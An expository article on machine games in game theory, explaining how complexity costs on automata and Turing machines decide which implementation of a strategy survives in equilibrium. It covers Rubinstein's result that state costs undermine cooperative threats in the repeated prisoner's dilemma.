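# Machine-complexity costs in game theory: choosing among implementations of the same behaviour

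## Strategies, machines and what it costs to run them

In game theory, a complexity cost is the amount by which the size, running time, memory or use of randomness of a player's decision procedure lowers that player's payoff. Standard game theory has no such cost and evaluates a plan of action by its outcomes, so two procedures that always choose the same actions count as one plan. Models with complexity costs treat them as different choices. In these models, called machine games, each player chooses a machine (a finite automaton or a Turing machine) to carry out a strategy. A player's payoff depends on what all the chosen machines do and on how complex the player's own machine is.

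Many machines can carry out the same strategy. The main question about machine games is when equilibrium forces players to use the least complex of these machines, and what they lose by doing so. Economists raised this question in the 1980s for repeated games, and computer scientists later studied it for Turing machines whose running time reduces the player's payoff. It also arises when developers penalise length or computation in training AI systems, because the way of producing a behaviour that uses less of either may be harder for people to read.

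Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that economics needed an account of "bounded rationality". He complained that economists studied which choice is best and neglected the procedures by which people arrive at choices. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) formalised one part of that programme, the idea that rules of behaviour are costly to operate and that decision makers try to keep the cost down.

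### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Rubinstein used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The later examples with automata also use his payoffs, which are shown below with the row player's payoff first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defection gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The payoff is 3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. When this game is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

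Repeating a game gives the players many more strategies. After each round both players see what happened, and a strategy for the repeated game assigns an action to every possible history. Three rounds allow 21 histories (one before the first round, four after it and sixteen after the second), and so 2²¹ strategies, about two million. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies for a hundred rounds, written in decimal form, would have more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

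Many of these strategies differ only in ways that never affect play. A strategy in the formal sense has to cover histories that the strategy itself rules out. For example, a strategy that cooperates in round one must still specify what to do in round three after defecting in round one. Neyman therefore treats two strategies as equivalent if they lead to the same play against every strategy of the opponent. Only the opponent's past moves then matter, and the two million strategies for three rounds reduce to 2⁷, or 128, classes.

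### Moore machines

A strategy fixes what a player does after each history but leaves open how the player keeps track of the history. A machine fills that in. Rubinstein used Moore machines, a type of finite automaton that Edward F. Moore described in 1956. A Moore machine for this game has four parts:

- a finite set of states, Q;
- an initial state, q⁰;
- an output function λ, which assigns C or D to each state;
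- a transition function μ, which gives the next state from the current state and the other player's move.

In round t the machine is in some state qᵗ and outputs λ(qᵗ). The other player makes a move s, and the next state is μ(qᵗ, s). The transition function μ does not need the owner's move as an input, because the current state already determines that move. The machine's only record of the past is its current state.

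Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats the other player's last move. A machine with two states, q_C and q_D, is enough to implement it. The machine starts in q_C, outputs C in q_C and D in q_D, and goes to q_C whenever the other player cooperates and to q_D whenever the other player defects.

Here is another machine for tit for tat, this time with three states and starting in state a:

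| State | Output | Next state if the other plays C | Next state if the other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | C | b | c |
| b | C | a | c |
| c | D | b | c |

Suppose the opponent plays C, C, D, C. The two-state machine passes through q_C, q_C, q_C, q_D, q_C, and the three-state machine through a, b, a, c, b. Both output C, C, C, D, C. Their outputs also match for any other sequence of moves, since every C leads to a state that outputs C and every D leads to one that outputs D. The two machines are therefore behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input. The larger machine's extra state distinguishes odd-length runs of cooperation from even-length ones, which never affects the output.

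### The smallest machine for a strategy

A mechanical procedure removes such waste. It first deletes any state that no sequence of inputs can reach. It then groups the remaining states by output, splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, and repeats the splitting until nothing changes. The University of Cambridge's *Sequential Logic Simplification* notes explain this grouping method for Moore machines in general. In the three-state machine, the first grouping is {a, b} and {c}. If the other player cooperates, a and b both lead into {a, b}; if the other player defects, both lead to c. No split is needed, so a and b merge, leaving the two-state machine for tit for tat.

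The procedure does not always shrink a machine. Rubinstein gives the example of a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for three rounds whatever the other player does, then returns to cooperation. His machine has one cooperative state q and three punishment states p₁, p₂ and p₃. The procedure first groups the punishment states together, since all of them output D. It then separates p₃, because only p₃ leads back to q, and finally separates p₂ from p₁, because p₂ leads to p₃. The machine needs all four states to count the rounds of punishment.

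One can find the minimum size without writing down any machine. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define the complexity of a strategy as the number of distinct strategies it induces after all possible histories, and observe that this equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that implements it. Tit for tat induces two strategies, which are tit for tat itself when the other player has just cooperated and a version that opens with D when the other player has just defected.

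A machine's future behaviour depends only on its current state, so histories that call for different continuations must lead to different states. A machine therefore needs at least as many states as the strategy has continuations. The smallest machine has exactly that many, because one can build a machine with one state per continuation. In each state it plays the continuation's first move, and the other player's move then takes it to the state for the continuation that remains. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, describes the result as an analogue of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the corresponding result in computer science for automata that recognise sets of strings. It follows that no finite machine can implement a strategy with infinitely many continuations, such as playing C, then D, then C and two Ds, then C and three Ds, and so on without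 end.

Kalai and Stanford's count includes histories in which the player departs from his or her own strategy, so the matching automaton has to read its owner's moves as well as the opponent's. Consider the plan "always cooperate, but if I ever defect, defect from then on". It has two continuations on their count, but an ordinary Moore machine needs only one state, which outputs C, because the machine never defects. Neyman points out that this difference does not affect Nash equilibrium. It does affect subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each strategy to be a best reply after every history, including histories that begin with the player's own mistake.

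This kind of minimisation preserves the whole strategy, including the parts that are never used. The grim strategy cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. Its smallest machine has two states, one of which is a threat state that exists only to punish a defection. When two such machines play each other, neither reaches its threat state. That state still can't be merged with the cooperative one, because the machine would then behave differently against an opponent who defected.

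### Payoffs over an infinite game and the folk theorem

Comparing machines in an infinitely repeated game requires reducing each infinite sequence of payoffs to a single number. Rubinstein used the limit of means, which is the long-run average payoff per round. This average always exists for finite machines. Two machines with m₁ and m₂ states can form at most m₁ × m₂ pairs of states, so some pair must recur, and play then repeats in a cycle. The long-run average is the average payoff over that cycle.

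If tit for tat meets a version of itself that opens with D, for instance, the two players take turns exploiting each other, and each averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If tit for tat meets a machine that always defects, it gets −1 in the first round and the defector gets 3, but both get 0 in every later round, so both average 0. Payoff differences confined to finitely many rounds don't affect the average.

Many outcomes are possible in equilibrium with these payoffs. A player who always defects guarantees an average payoff of at least 0, and an opponent who always defects can hold the player to 0. By the folk theorem, every mixture of the four payoff pairs that gives both players at least 0 is the payoff of some Nash equilibrium. Rubinstein notes that restricting the players to finite machines changes this result little, since the theorem still covers every such mixture whose weights are rational numbers.

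The proof constructs two machines that follow an agreed schedule of outcomes. If one player departs from the schedule, the other player's machine moves to a state that outputs D for ever. Suppose the schedule alternates between mutual cooperation and a round in which player 1 alone defects. Player 1 averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and player 2 averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Player 2 gets less than player 1, but would average at most 0 by deviating. Each machine needs three states, two for the schedule and one for the threat. Permanent cooperation, which gives each player 2, needs only the two-state grim machines.

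### Three ways to limit computation

Restricting players to finite machines is a weak constraint, and economists have tightened it in different ways. One way is to bound the number of states. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, applied such a bound to a game with a known last round. Without a bound, cooperation unravels in that game because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the start.

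The bound sustains cooperation by keeping the machines from counting to the last round. Suppose the game lasts T rounds and both players use the grim machine. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for T − 1 rounds and defect in the last. Defecting any earlier gains 1 at once and loses 2 in each remaining round. But a machine that receives only C as input and has to output C exactly T − 1 times before its first D must be in a new state every round, so it needs T states. If each player's limit is at least two states but fewer than T, the pair of grim machines is an equilibrium and the players cooperate in every round.

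Neyman's theorem also covers bounds much larger than the number of rounds. For every whole number k there is a length T₀ such that, if the game has T ≥ T₀ rounds and both bounds lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, some equilibrium in which the players randomise over machines gives payoffs within 1/k of the cooperative ones. In this equilibrium the players open with a coded exchange of Cs and Ds, which each has to confirm. Handling all the possible codes uses up the states that a player would need to count to the last round. Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998), extends the analysis from the prisoner's dilemma to two-player games in general. However, Neyman shows in his survey that once every player's bound is exponential in the number of rounds, the equilibrium payoffs are again those of the unrestricted game.

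The same survey restates results on how much a larger bound on states helps a player in a zero-sum game. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so each averages 0 when both play optimally. When n is large, a player with n states can average close to 0 by repeating a randomly chosen sequence of n moves, provided that the opponent's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in n. An opponent with exp(Kn) states, where K exceeds ln 2, can learn the sequence and win almost every round.

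Some models limit the number of states a machine can have but don't penalise states within the limit. A player allowed three states then has no reason to prefer the two-state machine for tit for tat to a three-state machine that behaves the same way, so these models cannot explain a choice between implementations of the same behaviour that both fit within the limit.

To give players a reason to prefer smaller machines, Rubinstein makes states costly through a lexicographic preference. A player wants the highest average payoff and counts states only to choose between machines that earn the same. Rubinstein showed that, under this preference, permanent cooperation is not a solution of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though the folk theorem allows it. The preference represents a cost that is positive but vanishingly small. Rubinstein chose it mainly for simplicity, and concedes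 that a real trade-off between payoff and complexity might be more natural. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, let preferences depend on both. In the simplest trade-off, a player pays a fee γ per state per round, and maximises the average payoff minus γ times the number of states.

The best machine can depend on which of the two kinds of cost is counted. Suppose an opponent's machine cooperates for one round, then defects until the other player cooperates in one of the rounds when it is defecting, and then goes back to cooperating. Three replies are worth considering.

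| Reply | States | Average payoff | Payoff after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always D | 1 | 0 | −γ |
| Always C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 − γ |
| Alternate D and C | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2γ |

No machine of any size averages more than 1 against this opponent. A player with lexicographic preferences alternates, and would do so even if alternating took a thousand states. A player who pays the fee alternates only if γ is below 0.5. Above that, the fee for the second state exceeds the payoff it adds, so the player does better by cooperating in every round. Both players rank behaviourally equivalent machines the same way, since such machines earn equal payoffs and differ only in their number of states.

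### What the cost covers

Rubinstein thought of the cost as maintenance, so every state in the machine adds to it, whether play visits that state in every round or never. He calls the measure "very naive" and mentions that it could also include the complexity of the transition function. Chen lists several reasons why players might value simplicity: a complex strategy may be more expensive to execute, more likely to break down, harder to learn or more costly to maintain. Later models replace the automaton with a Turing machine and can include computation time in the cost.

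All these are costs of running a rule. Rubinstein explicitly leaves out the cost of working out which rule is best. Although weighing payoff against size is, if anything, harder than looking for the highest payoff alone, the players in his model choose among all finite machines without effort or error, so they always know if a smaller machine would earn the same payoff.

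## Why a costly machine loses to a cheaper one that behaves the same

A player who knows what every machine does and costs has no reason to keep a machine if a cheaper one behaves identically. For example, tit for tat can be implemented with two states or three. If each state costs γ per round, the three-state machine nets γ less per round than the two-state machine against every opponent, because both earn the same payoffs in the game. Against an opponent that also plays tit for tat, both cooperate forever and average 2, so the smaller machine nets 2 − 2γ and the larger 2 − 3γ. Against an opponent that always defects, both average 0, so they net −2γ and −3γ.

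Suppose two machines, M and M′, behave the same, but M′ has the lower complexity cost. If the cost varies with the input, as running time does, suppose it is lower for M′ on every input.

1. M and M′ give the same actions, or the same distribution of actions, on every input.
2. The other players' machines respond only to actions, so they behave the same way whether they face M or M′.
3. The part of the owner's payoff that depends on actions is therefore the same with either machine.
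4. With actions held fixed, the owner's payoff strictly falls as the cost rises, so the owner does better with M′.

A best response is a machine that does at least as well as any other available machine against the ones the other players have chosen. The costly machine M is never a best response, because the cheaper machine M′ does better whatever the others choose. Every machine used in a Nash equilibrium is a best response, so no equilibrium contains M. This is also true when players randomise, since a player who uses M with probability 0.2 gains by moving that probability to M′. Lexicographic preferences give the same result.

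The least complex machine for a given behaviour may still not be a best response, because another behaviour may earn a higher payoff. For example, the smallest machine that always cooperates has one state, but against a constant defector it does worse than the one-state machine that always defects.

Halpern and Pass (2008) apply this reasoning to Turing machines in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*. They study when players can replace a trusted mediator with a protocol they run themselves. Their definition requires that, in every game of a given class, players who are willing to use the mediator are also willing to run the protocol. If the class consists of games in which players strictly prefer lower complexity, the protocol has to be the least complex algorithm for its task, because otherwise a player would switch to the one that is.

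### Inputs that never occur

In the Bayesian machine games of Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a cheaper machine can displace M if it matches M on every input that occurs with positive probability, whatever it does on the rest. Players choose machines before they learn their private information and judge each machine by its expected payoff over everything they might learn, so an input with probability zero adds nothing to that expectation.

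In one of their examples, a player receives a large odd number at random and can say whether it is prime. Suppose the player's machine first checks whether the number is even. The number is always odd, so a machine without this check gives the same answers in the game at a lower cost. The two machines may still give different answers for even numbers, in which case they are not behaviourally equivalent.

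A player can save more when fewer inputs are possible. In the same game, a correct answer has a payoff of 2, a wrong one −1000 and declining to answer 1, while running a primality test costs 2. A player who doesn't know which number will arrive should decline, because a correct answer after a test leaves 2 − 2 = 0. But if only one particular prime could arrive, the player could earn the full 2 with a machine that outputs "prime" without reading its input, because it gives the same answer as a primality test on the only possible input.

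This version of the argument rules out more machines, but the result depends on the opponents. A lower-cost machine that is equivalent to M is better against all opponents, but one that matches M only on some inputs is sure to be better only if the other players' choices produce only those inputs. For example, when two grim machines play each other, neither ever receives D as an input, so either player could drop the threat state by switching to the machine that always cooperates.

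The saving also depends on what the complexity cost measures. Unused parts add to a cost based on the number of states or lines of program. If the cost is based on running time, a branch that never runs adds nothing, but any check the machine makes to decide whether to run it still adds to the cost.

If an input is rare but possible, the player weighs the cost of handling it against the expected loss from mishandling it. Suppose a branch adds k to the machine's cost and prevents a loss of L on an input that has probability p. The player keeps the branch only if pL is greater than k. If the loss is 1000 and the branch costs 0.5, the player drops the branch when the input's probability is below 1 in 2,000, and takes the loss whenever that input occurs.

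### Free steps

Step 4 fails if the cost is constant over some range of complexity. Halpern and Pass consider games in which the first T steps of computation add no cost, and others in which small differences in complexity don't change the cost. In the first kind of game, two equivalent machines that both finish within T steps earn the same payoff, so an equilibrium can contain either.

Halpern and Pass make this exception because strict preference would require a protocol to use the least computation possible. Players could rarely confirm that one did, since computer scientists have proved very few algorithms optimal in the number of steps. Halpern and Pass also find it natural for a player to be indifferent to small differences in computation.

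Even when cost is flat over a range of complexity, a machine in that range loses to a cheaper equivalent outside it. If cost rises with each started block of 1,000 steps, machines that take 1,200 and 1,900 steps cost the same. An equivalent machine that takes 900 steps costs less, so a player would choose it over either of them.

### The cost of finding or adopting another machine

Halpern and Pass allow the complexity cost to include the cost of searching for a better machine and the psychological cost of switching to it. For a player who already has M, M′ may then cost less to run but more in total.

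Halpern and Pass use switching costs to justify ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing machines. This is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. But if changing machines costs slightly more than ε, nobody gains by doing it, so the ε-equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game that includes the switching cost. Halpern and Pass think this argument especially suits cryptographic protocols whose designers make them freely available, for instance on a web page. Players can use the published protocol as it is, but would have to work to implement an alternative.

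Frequent use can justify the one-time cost of switching to a cheaper machine. Suppose a published protocol costs 12 each time it runs, and an equivalent program would cost 9 per run but 5 to write. A player who needs the protocol once keeps the published version. A player who needs it twice writes the new program, because spending 5 saves 6.

Switching costs can also explain too much. Halpern and Pass show that a high enough cost on all the alternatives turns any computable choice of strategies into an equilibrium, and they raise the objection that their framework could then "explain" any behaviour. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be suboptimal because changing is a burden. That is a good reason to include the cost, but an account that infers the size of the cost from the behaviour it is meant to explain still needs separate evidence for that size.

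### Races and visible effort

Halpern and Pass let a player's payoff depend on the complexity of everyone's machines. For instance, a player might care only about finishing in fewer steps than a rival. If the rival takes 100 steps, equivalent machines that take 40 and 90 steps are equally good, so the 90-step machine can be a best response. A machine that takes 120 steps can't be a best response if either of the faster ones is available.

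The argument fails here because the player doesn't care about the margin of victory. If each step also reduces the player's payoff, 40 steps are strictly better than 90. Switching to an equivalent machine doesn't change the rival's step count, so the rival's complexity is no reason to keep the slower machine.

A costlier machine may earn more than a cheaper one with the same output if other players respond to more than actions. When they can see how long a machine takes or read its program, they may respond differently to the two machines. For example, a player might choose a longer program despite its cost because others can read it and will cooperate with it.

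### Cheaper machines that nobody has found

The definition of equilibrium compares a player's machine with every permitted machine, including those that nobody has written. Halpern and Pass, like Rubinstein, assume that players know the best machine without having to search for it. They consider the assumption suitable for players with enough experience or theoretical understanding of the game.

The history of primality testing shows how demanding the assumption is. In 2004 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a deterministic test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the number of digits. The Turing machine that runs this test was already among the possible machines in 1990. So in a game with large enough numbers and a strict penalty for running time, a player in 1990 who used a slower deterministic test was not playing a best response,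 even though nobody yet knew the faster test.

Economists can avoid this by limiting the permitted set to machines the players know. Halpern and Pass instead suggest letting a machine's cost depend on facts the player is unsure of. Suppose a new machine is equally likely to cost 4 or 20. Its expected cost is 12, so a player whose present machine costs 10 does better to keep it, even if the new one would have cost only 4.

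### Functions with no fastest program

Every strategy that a finite automaton can implement has a smallest automaton, which the merging procedure finds. But Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no program with the fastest running time on a Turing machine.

*Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) surveys Blum's speedup theorem, which holds for any computable function r with r(n) > n, however fast r grows. For each such r, there is a computable function f such that, for every program P that computes f, another program Q also computes f and satisfies r(time of Q on x) ≤ time of P on x for all but finitely many inputs x. If r(n) = 2ⁿ, Q takes at most the logarithm of P's time on those inputs. Weisstein's *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* presents essentially this case. The theorem also applies to Q, so there is an endless sequence of faster programs.

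The proof constructs f from a list of all programs, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. Each program has a time budget that depends on the input, and the budgets shrink steeply along the list. To set f(x), the construction runs the programs up to Pₓ within their budgets. If any that are still on the list finish in time, it gives f(x) a value different from all their outputs and removes them from the list. Any program that computes f must therefore exceed its budget on all but finitely many inputs.

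The obvious way to compute f is slow because it keeps running the early programs, which have the largest budgets. But the construction strikes off each program at most once, so for any number u, the programs before Pᵤ stop affecting f beyond some input. A faster program stores the values of f up to that input in a table and afterwards runs only Pᵤ and its successors, whose budgets are much smaller. If some program Pⱼ computes f, choosing u = j + 1 gives a faster one.

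This doesn't provide a way to find the faster program. In general, nobody can tell which of the early programs the construction will still strike off, so nobody can tell how long the table must be. Blum proved that when r is large enough, no algorithm can convert every program for f into a faster one. A player may therefore know that a cheaper machine exists but have no general method for finding it.

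Hartmanis and Hopcroft point out in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* that the theorem does not cover every function. The functions it covers come from special constructions like this one, and van Emde Boas thinks it highly unlikely that they correspond to any interesting mathematical theory. The speedup is also asymptotic. On any single input the running time is a whole number of steps and can't keep falling forever, so the later a program comes in the sequence, the larger the inputs must be before it is faster. Van Emde Boas mentions the objection that a program that is faster only on inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless in practice.

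In a machine game where only finitely many inputs can occur, some machine for f has the lowest expected running time, because running times are whole numbers and only finitely many combinations of them average below a given value. If infinitely many inputs can occur, the theorem alone doesn't determine whether such a machine exists, because the faster program may be slower on the small inputs that carry most of the probability. But a player who compares programs only by their times on all sufficiently large inputs has no fastest program for f, so by the replacement argument no equilibrium contains a program that computes f.

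Adding program length to a cost based on running time restores a lowest-cost program. Suppose the cost is the expected running time plus w times the program's length, where w is positive, and some program for f has a total cost of C. Any program for f with a lower total cost must be shorter than C/w. Only finitely many programs are that short, so some program for f has the lowest cost. However, Helm and Young (1971) prove in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups* that for some functions a much faster program must be much longer, and that the necessary increase in length grows faster than any computable function.

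### A lookup table and an algorithm

The cheapest machine can depend on which resources count toward its cost, even in a small, finite task. Suppose a player must say whether a number from 1 to 1,000 is prime. One machine looks up the answer in a table with an entry for each number, and the other tries possible divisors. Each machine's cost is its running time plus its length multiplied by a weight.

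| Machine | Length | Time | Cost with equal weights | Cost with length weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 110 |
| Algorithm | 50 | 400 | 450 | 405 |

The two machines give the same answers, so the choice between them depends on how length and running time are weighted. The algorithm replaces the table at equal weights, the two cost the same when length is weighted about 0.41, and the table replaces the algorithm when length is weighted 0.1. If one machine were both shorter and faster, it would cost less at any positive weights. Halpern and Pass use a single number for complexity, but remark that a list of numbers may be more appropriate when several factors matter.

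New hardware can change the ranking too. Halpern and Pass note that a faster computer changes a player's payoffs, and they call an equilibrium computationally robust if it remains an equilibrium, at least approximately, under every speedup up to a given size. Suppose a new computer runs the algorithm ten times as fast but finds table entries no faster. The algorithm then takes 40 steps and costs 90 or 45, depending on the weights, so it has the lower cost in both columns.

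The best machine also depends on which inputs occur. If only 20 of the thousand numbers ever occur, the player can use a table with 20 entries. Its length is 20 and it needs at most 10 steps, so with equal weights it costs at most 30, and the player prefers it to both larger machines.

Transparency is how well an outsider can tell from a machine why it acts as it does, and neither length nor time measures it. A reader can look up 391 in the full table at once and see the answer "composite", but not the reason, which is that 391 = 17 × 23. A wrong entry would look like any other. The algorithm makes the rule explicit, though checking a single answer by hand could mean following 400 steps. Another program of the same length and speed might rely on an obscure shortcut that makes it harder to understand. The table with 20 entries is very easy to read, but someone who saw only that table might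 not realise that it had anything to do with primes.

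## Finite automata in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player who drops the threat state from a grim machine saves a state but no longer deters the other player from defecting. Rubinstein worked out in 1986 what cooperation remains when players drop threats in this way.

With the lexicographic preferences of his model, a pair of machines is a Nash equilibrium if, for each player, no other machine would earn more against the opponent's machine and no smaller machine would earn as much.

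### Threats that play never reaches

Two grim machines pass the test on payoffs, because each player averages 2 and a player who ever defects averages at most 0 from then on. They fail the test on size, because the one-state machine that always cooperates also averages 2 against grim. The table shows the changes the players would want to make from there.

| Player 1's machine | Player 2's machine | Average payoffs | Who would switch |
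|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | Grim | 2, 2 | Either player, to always C, which earns the same with one state fewer |
| Always C | Grim | 2, 2 | Player 2, to always D, which earns 3 |
| Always C | Always D | −1, 3 | Player 1, to always D, which earns 0 |
| Always D | Always D | 0, 0 | Nobody |

The table shows that in every pair of machines except the last, at least one player has a reason to choose a different machine. It isn't a record of play, because the players in the model choose their machines once and simultaneously. Two constant defectors are in equilibrium because neither player can average more than 0 against constant defection, and no machine has fewer than one state.

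Tit for tat fails for the same reason. Two tit for tat machines cooperate from the first round, so neither enters the state q_D, and a player can replace tit for tat with always C at no loss. The other player could then earn 3 by always defecting.

Chen points out that no pair of machines that cooperate in every round is an equilibrium under these preferences, whatever punishment they include. Each player could produce the same play with the one-state machine that always cooperates, so in equilibrium both would have to use that machine. But then either could gain by defecting. A longer or harsher punishment only adds states that play never reaches.

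### A punishment at the start

Players can keep a threat if they also need the threat state for something else. Rubinstein gives the example of a two-state machine that defects in the first round. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2018) calls the machine's states Showoff and Cooperative.

| State | Output | Next state if the other plays C | Next state if the other plays D |
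|---|---|---|---|
| Showoff (initial) | D | Showoff | Cooperative |
| Cooperative | C | Cooperative | Showoff |

If both players use this machine, both defect in round one, then move to Cooperative and cooperate for ever. Each player's long-run average payoff is 2, because the single round of mutual defection doesn't affect it.

Now suppose one player considers a smaller machine. There are only two machines with one state:

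- Always D earns 0 in the first round, which sends the opponent's machine to Cooperative. It then earns 3, which sends the opponent's machine back to Showoff. This repeats, for an average of 1.5.
- Always C never gets the opponent's machine out of Showoff, because that machine moves on only after the other player defects. It earns −1 in every round.

Both one-state machines earn less than 2, and no larger machine earns more than 2. A player can get more than 2 in a round only by defecting when the opponent's machine is in Cooperative, which yields 3. The opponent's machine is in Showoff in the next round, where the player gets at most 0, so the two rounds average at most 1.5. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

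In the grim pair, a player could drop the state that outputs D and still cooperate with the opponent. Here a player needs that state to get through the opening, and the same state also deters defection. The equilibrium also survives a substantial deduction for each state. If each state reduces the payoff by γ, the two-state machine yields 2 − 2γ and always defecting yields 1.5 − γ, so the player keeps the two-state machine as long as γ is at most 0.5.

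### Semi-perfect equilibrium

This pair is stable when the players choose their machines, but not after the first round. From round two on, both machines are in Cooperative, and neither returns to Showoff unless a player defects. A player who could change machines at that point would switch to always C, which earns 2 with one state.

Rubinstein's maintenance cost applies to each state in every round, even if the state has already been used. A player therefore reduces future costs by dropping a state it no longer needs. For this reason, Rubinstein required each machine to be optimal at the start of every round, and called a pair of machines that meets this requirement a semi-perfect equilibrium.

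Let M(q) be the machine M started in state q, and let q₁ᵗ and q₂ᵗ be the states of the chosen machines M₁ and M₂ in round t. The pair (M₁, M₂) is a semi-perfect equilibrium if M₁(q₁ᵗ) and M₂(q₂ᵗ) form a Nash equilibrium for every t. Every semi-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because both machines are in their initial states at t = 1. The condition resembles subgame perfection but applies only on the path of play.

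In a semi-perfect equilibrium, play must return to every state infinitely often, because a player would drop any state after its last use. Players can still threaten each other, but they have to carry out the threat with states they also use in regular play.

The opponent's machine in the earlier comparison of three replies can do this. It cooperates for one round, then defects until the other player cooperates. If both players use this machine and one starts in the defecting state, one cooperates while the other defects, and they swap roles every round. Each averages 1. A player who refuses to cooperate when their turn comes faces an opponent who keeps defecting, and averages 0. The defecting state therefore both rewards a player for having cooperated and punishes an opponent who doesn't.

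### The cycle in a semi-perfect equilibrium

Two finite machines end up in a cycle, possibly after an introductory part that they play once. Rubinstein proves three lemmas about this cycle, each by showing that if it were false, a player could find either a smaller machine or one with a higher payoff.

**Lemma 1.** Suppose player 1's machine is in the same state in two rounds of the cycle. Then player 2's average payoff over the stretch between those rounds equals player 2's average over the whole cycle. If the average over the stretch were higher, player 2 could do better with a machine that repeats the stretch forever, since player 1's machine ends the stretch in the state in which it began. If the average were lower, the rest of the cycle would have a higher average, and player 2 could repeat that instead.

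**Lemma 2.** Neither machine is in the same state twice within one cycle. Suppose player 1's machine is the first to return to an earlier state, after h rounds, and player 2's machine does not return to its own earlier state at the same time. Player 2's machine has then used at least h + 1 states. By Lemma 1, player 2 would get the same average by repeating those h rounds, which takes only h states, so player 2 would switch to the smaller machine. Each machine's state therefore identifies its exact position in the cycle.

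**Lemma 3.** Whenever one player changes action between consecutive rounds of the cycle, so does the other. Suppose the players try to repeat the following three rounds, which would give each an average payoff of 4/3.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | C | C | D |
| Player 2 | C | D | C |

Player 1 needs only one cooperative state, not two, to count the rounds before defecting. Player 2 changes from C to D in round 2, so player 1's machine can stay in the cooperative state while player 2 cooperates and leave it when player 2 defects. Player 2's change of action thus replaces player 1's counting, which Rubinstein describes as a "free" service. Player 1 would drop the extra state, so this schedule can't be part of an equilibrium.

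Under Lemma 3, the players must change actions together. With two actions each, play can therefore move from (C, C) only to (D, D), and from (C, D) only to (D, C), so all the outcomes in a cycle lie on one diagonal of the payoff table. This rules out the earlier schedule that alternated mutual cooperation with a defection by player 1 alone, because player 2 cooperated throughout.

### Why mutual cooperation drops out

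The lemmas still allow cycles made up of (C, C) and (D, D). Rubinstein shows that such a cycle can't occur in a semi-perfect equilibrium if the cycle includes even one round of mutual cooperation.

The simplest mixed case is a cycle of one round of (C, C) and one of (D, D), which gives each player an average of 1. Each machine has one state that outputs C and one that outputs D, so if a player defects when both should cooperate, the opponent's machine can respond in only two ways. If it moves to the state that outputs D, as it would have done after cooperation, a player who always defects earns 3 and 0 in turn and averages 1.5. If it stays in the state that outputs C, the defector earns 3 in every round. In both cases the player earns more by always defecting than by following the cycle.

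The same difficulty arises in longer cycles. Since every state belongs to the cycle, the opponent's machine can punish a defection only by jumping to another point in the cycle. The defector gains 1 immediately, so the jump deters defection only if it skips a stretch of rounds that would have given the defector more than the cycle's average payoff.

Because (D, D) pays 0, any stretch that pays more than the average contains a round of mutual cooperation. Cutting the stretch off after its last such round removes only zeros, so it stays above average. A defection in that last round must also be unprofitable, so the jump that follows the defection must skip another above-average stretch, which begins where the first one ended. Repeating this step produces a chain of above-average stretches. Because the cycle is finite, two of these stretches must end at the same round of the cycle. Between those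 two endpoints the chain covers a whole number of cycles, so its average there would have to exceed the cycle's average, which is impossible.

The only remaining payoffs are (0, 0), which comes from constant defection, and those from cycles of (D, C) and (C, D). If player 1 is the one who defects in a share α of the rounds, the average payoffs are

α(3, −1) + (1 − α)(−1, 3) = (4α − 1, 3 − 4α).

Both players' average payoffs must be above 0, since a one-state machine that always defects guarantees at least 0. This holds when α, the share of rounds in which player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, lies strictly between 1/4 and 3/4. Rubinstein shows that every rational α in this range is attainable. For α = 2/5, player 1 defects for two rounds while player 2 cooperates, and they then swap roles for three rounds, which gives average payoffs of 0.6 for player 1 and 1.4 for player 2.

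Player 1's machine for this cycle has five states. Two output D, and the machine advances from each of these only if player 2 cooperates; otherwise it returns to the first D state. The other three output C, and the machine advances from them whatever player 2 does. Player 2 must therefore cooperate twice in a row to reach the three profitable rounds in which player 1 cooperates. Player 2's machine works the same way, but with three D states and two C states.

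In all these cycles the two players' payoffs add up to 2, while permanent cooperation would give them a total of 4. Rubinstein contrasts this with three earlier studies that used bounded rationality to explain cooperation. Roy Radner, for example, had obtained nearly cooperative payoffs in the finitely repeated game by letting players ignore small gains, and Neyman had made cooperation possible by limiting the number of states. In Rubinstein's model a player can use as many states as the payoff justifies, so a defector can always count as far as necessary. The cost of states therefore undermines only the threats that protect cooperation.

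### Nash equilibria of the machine game

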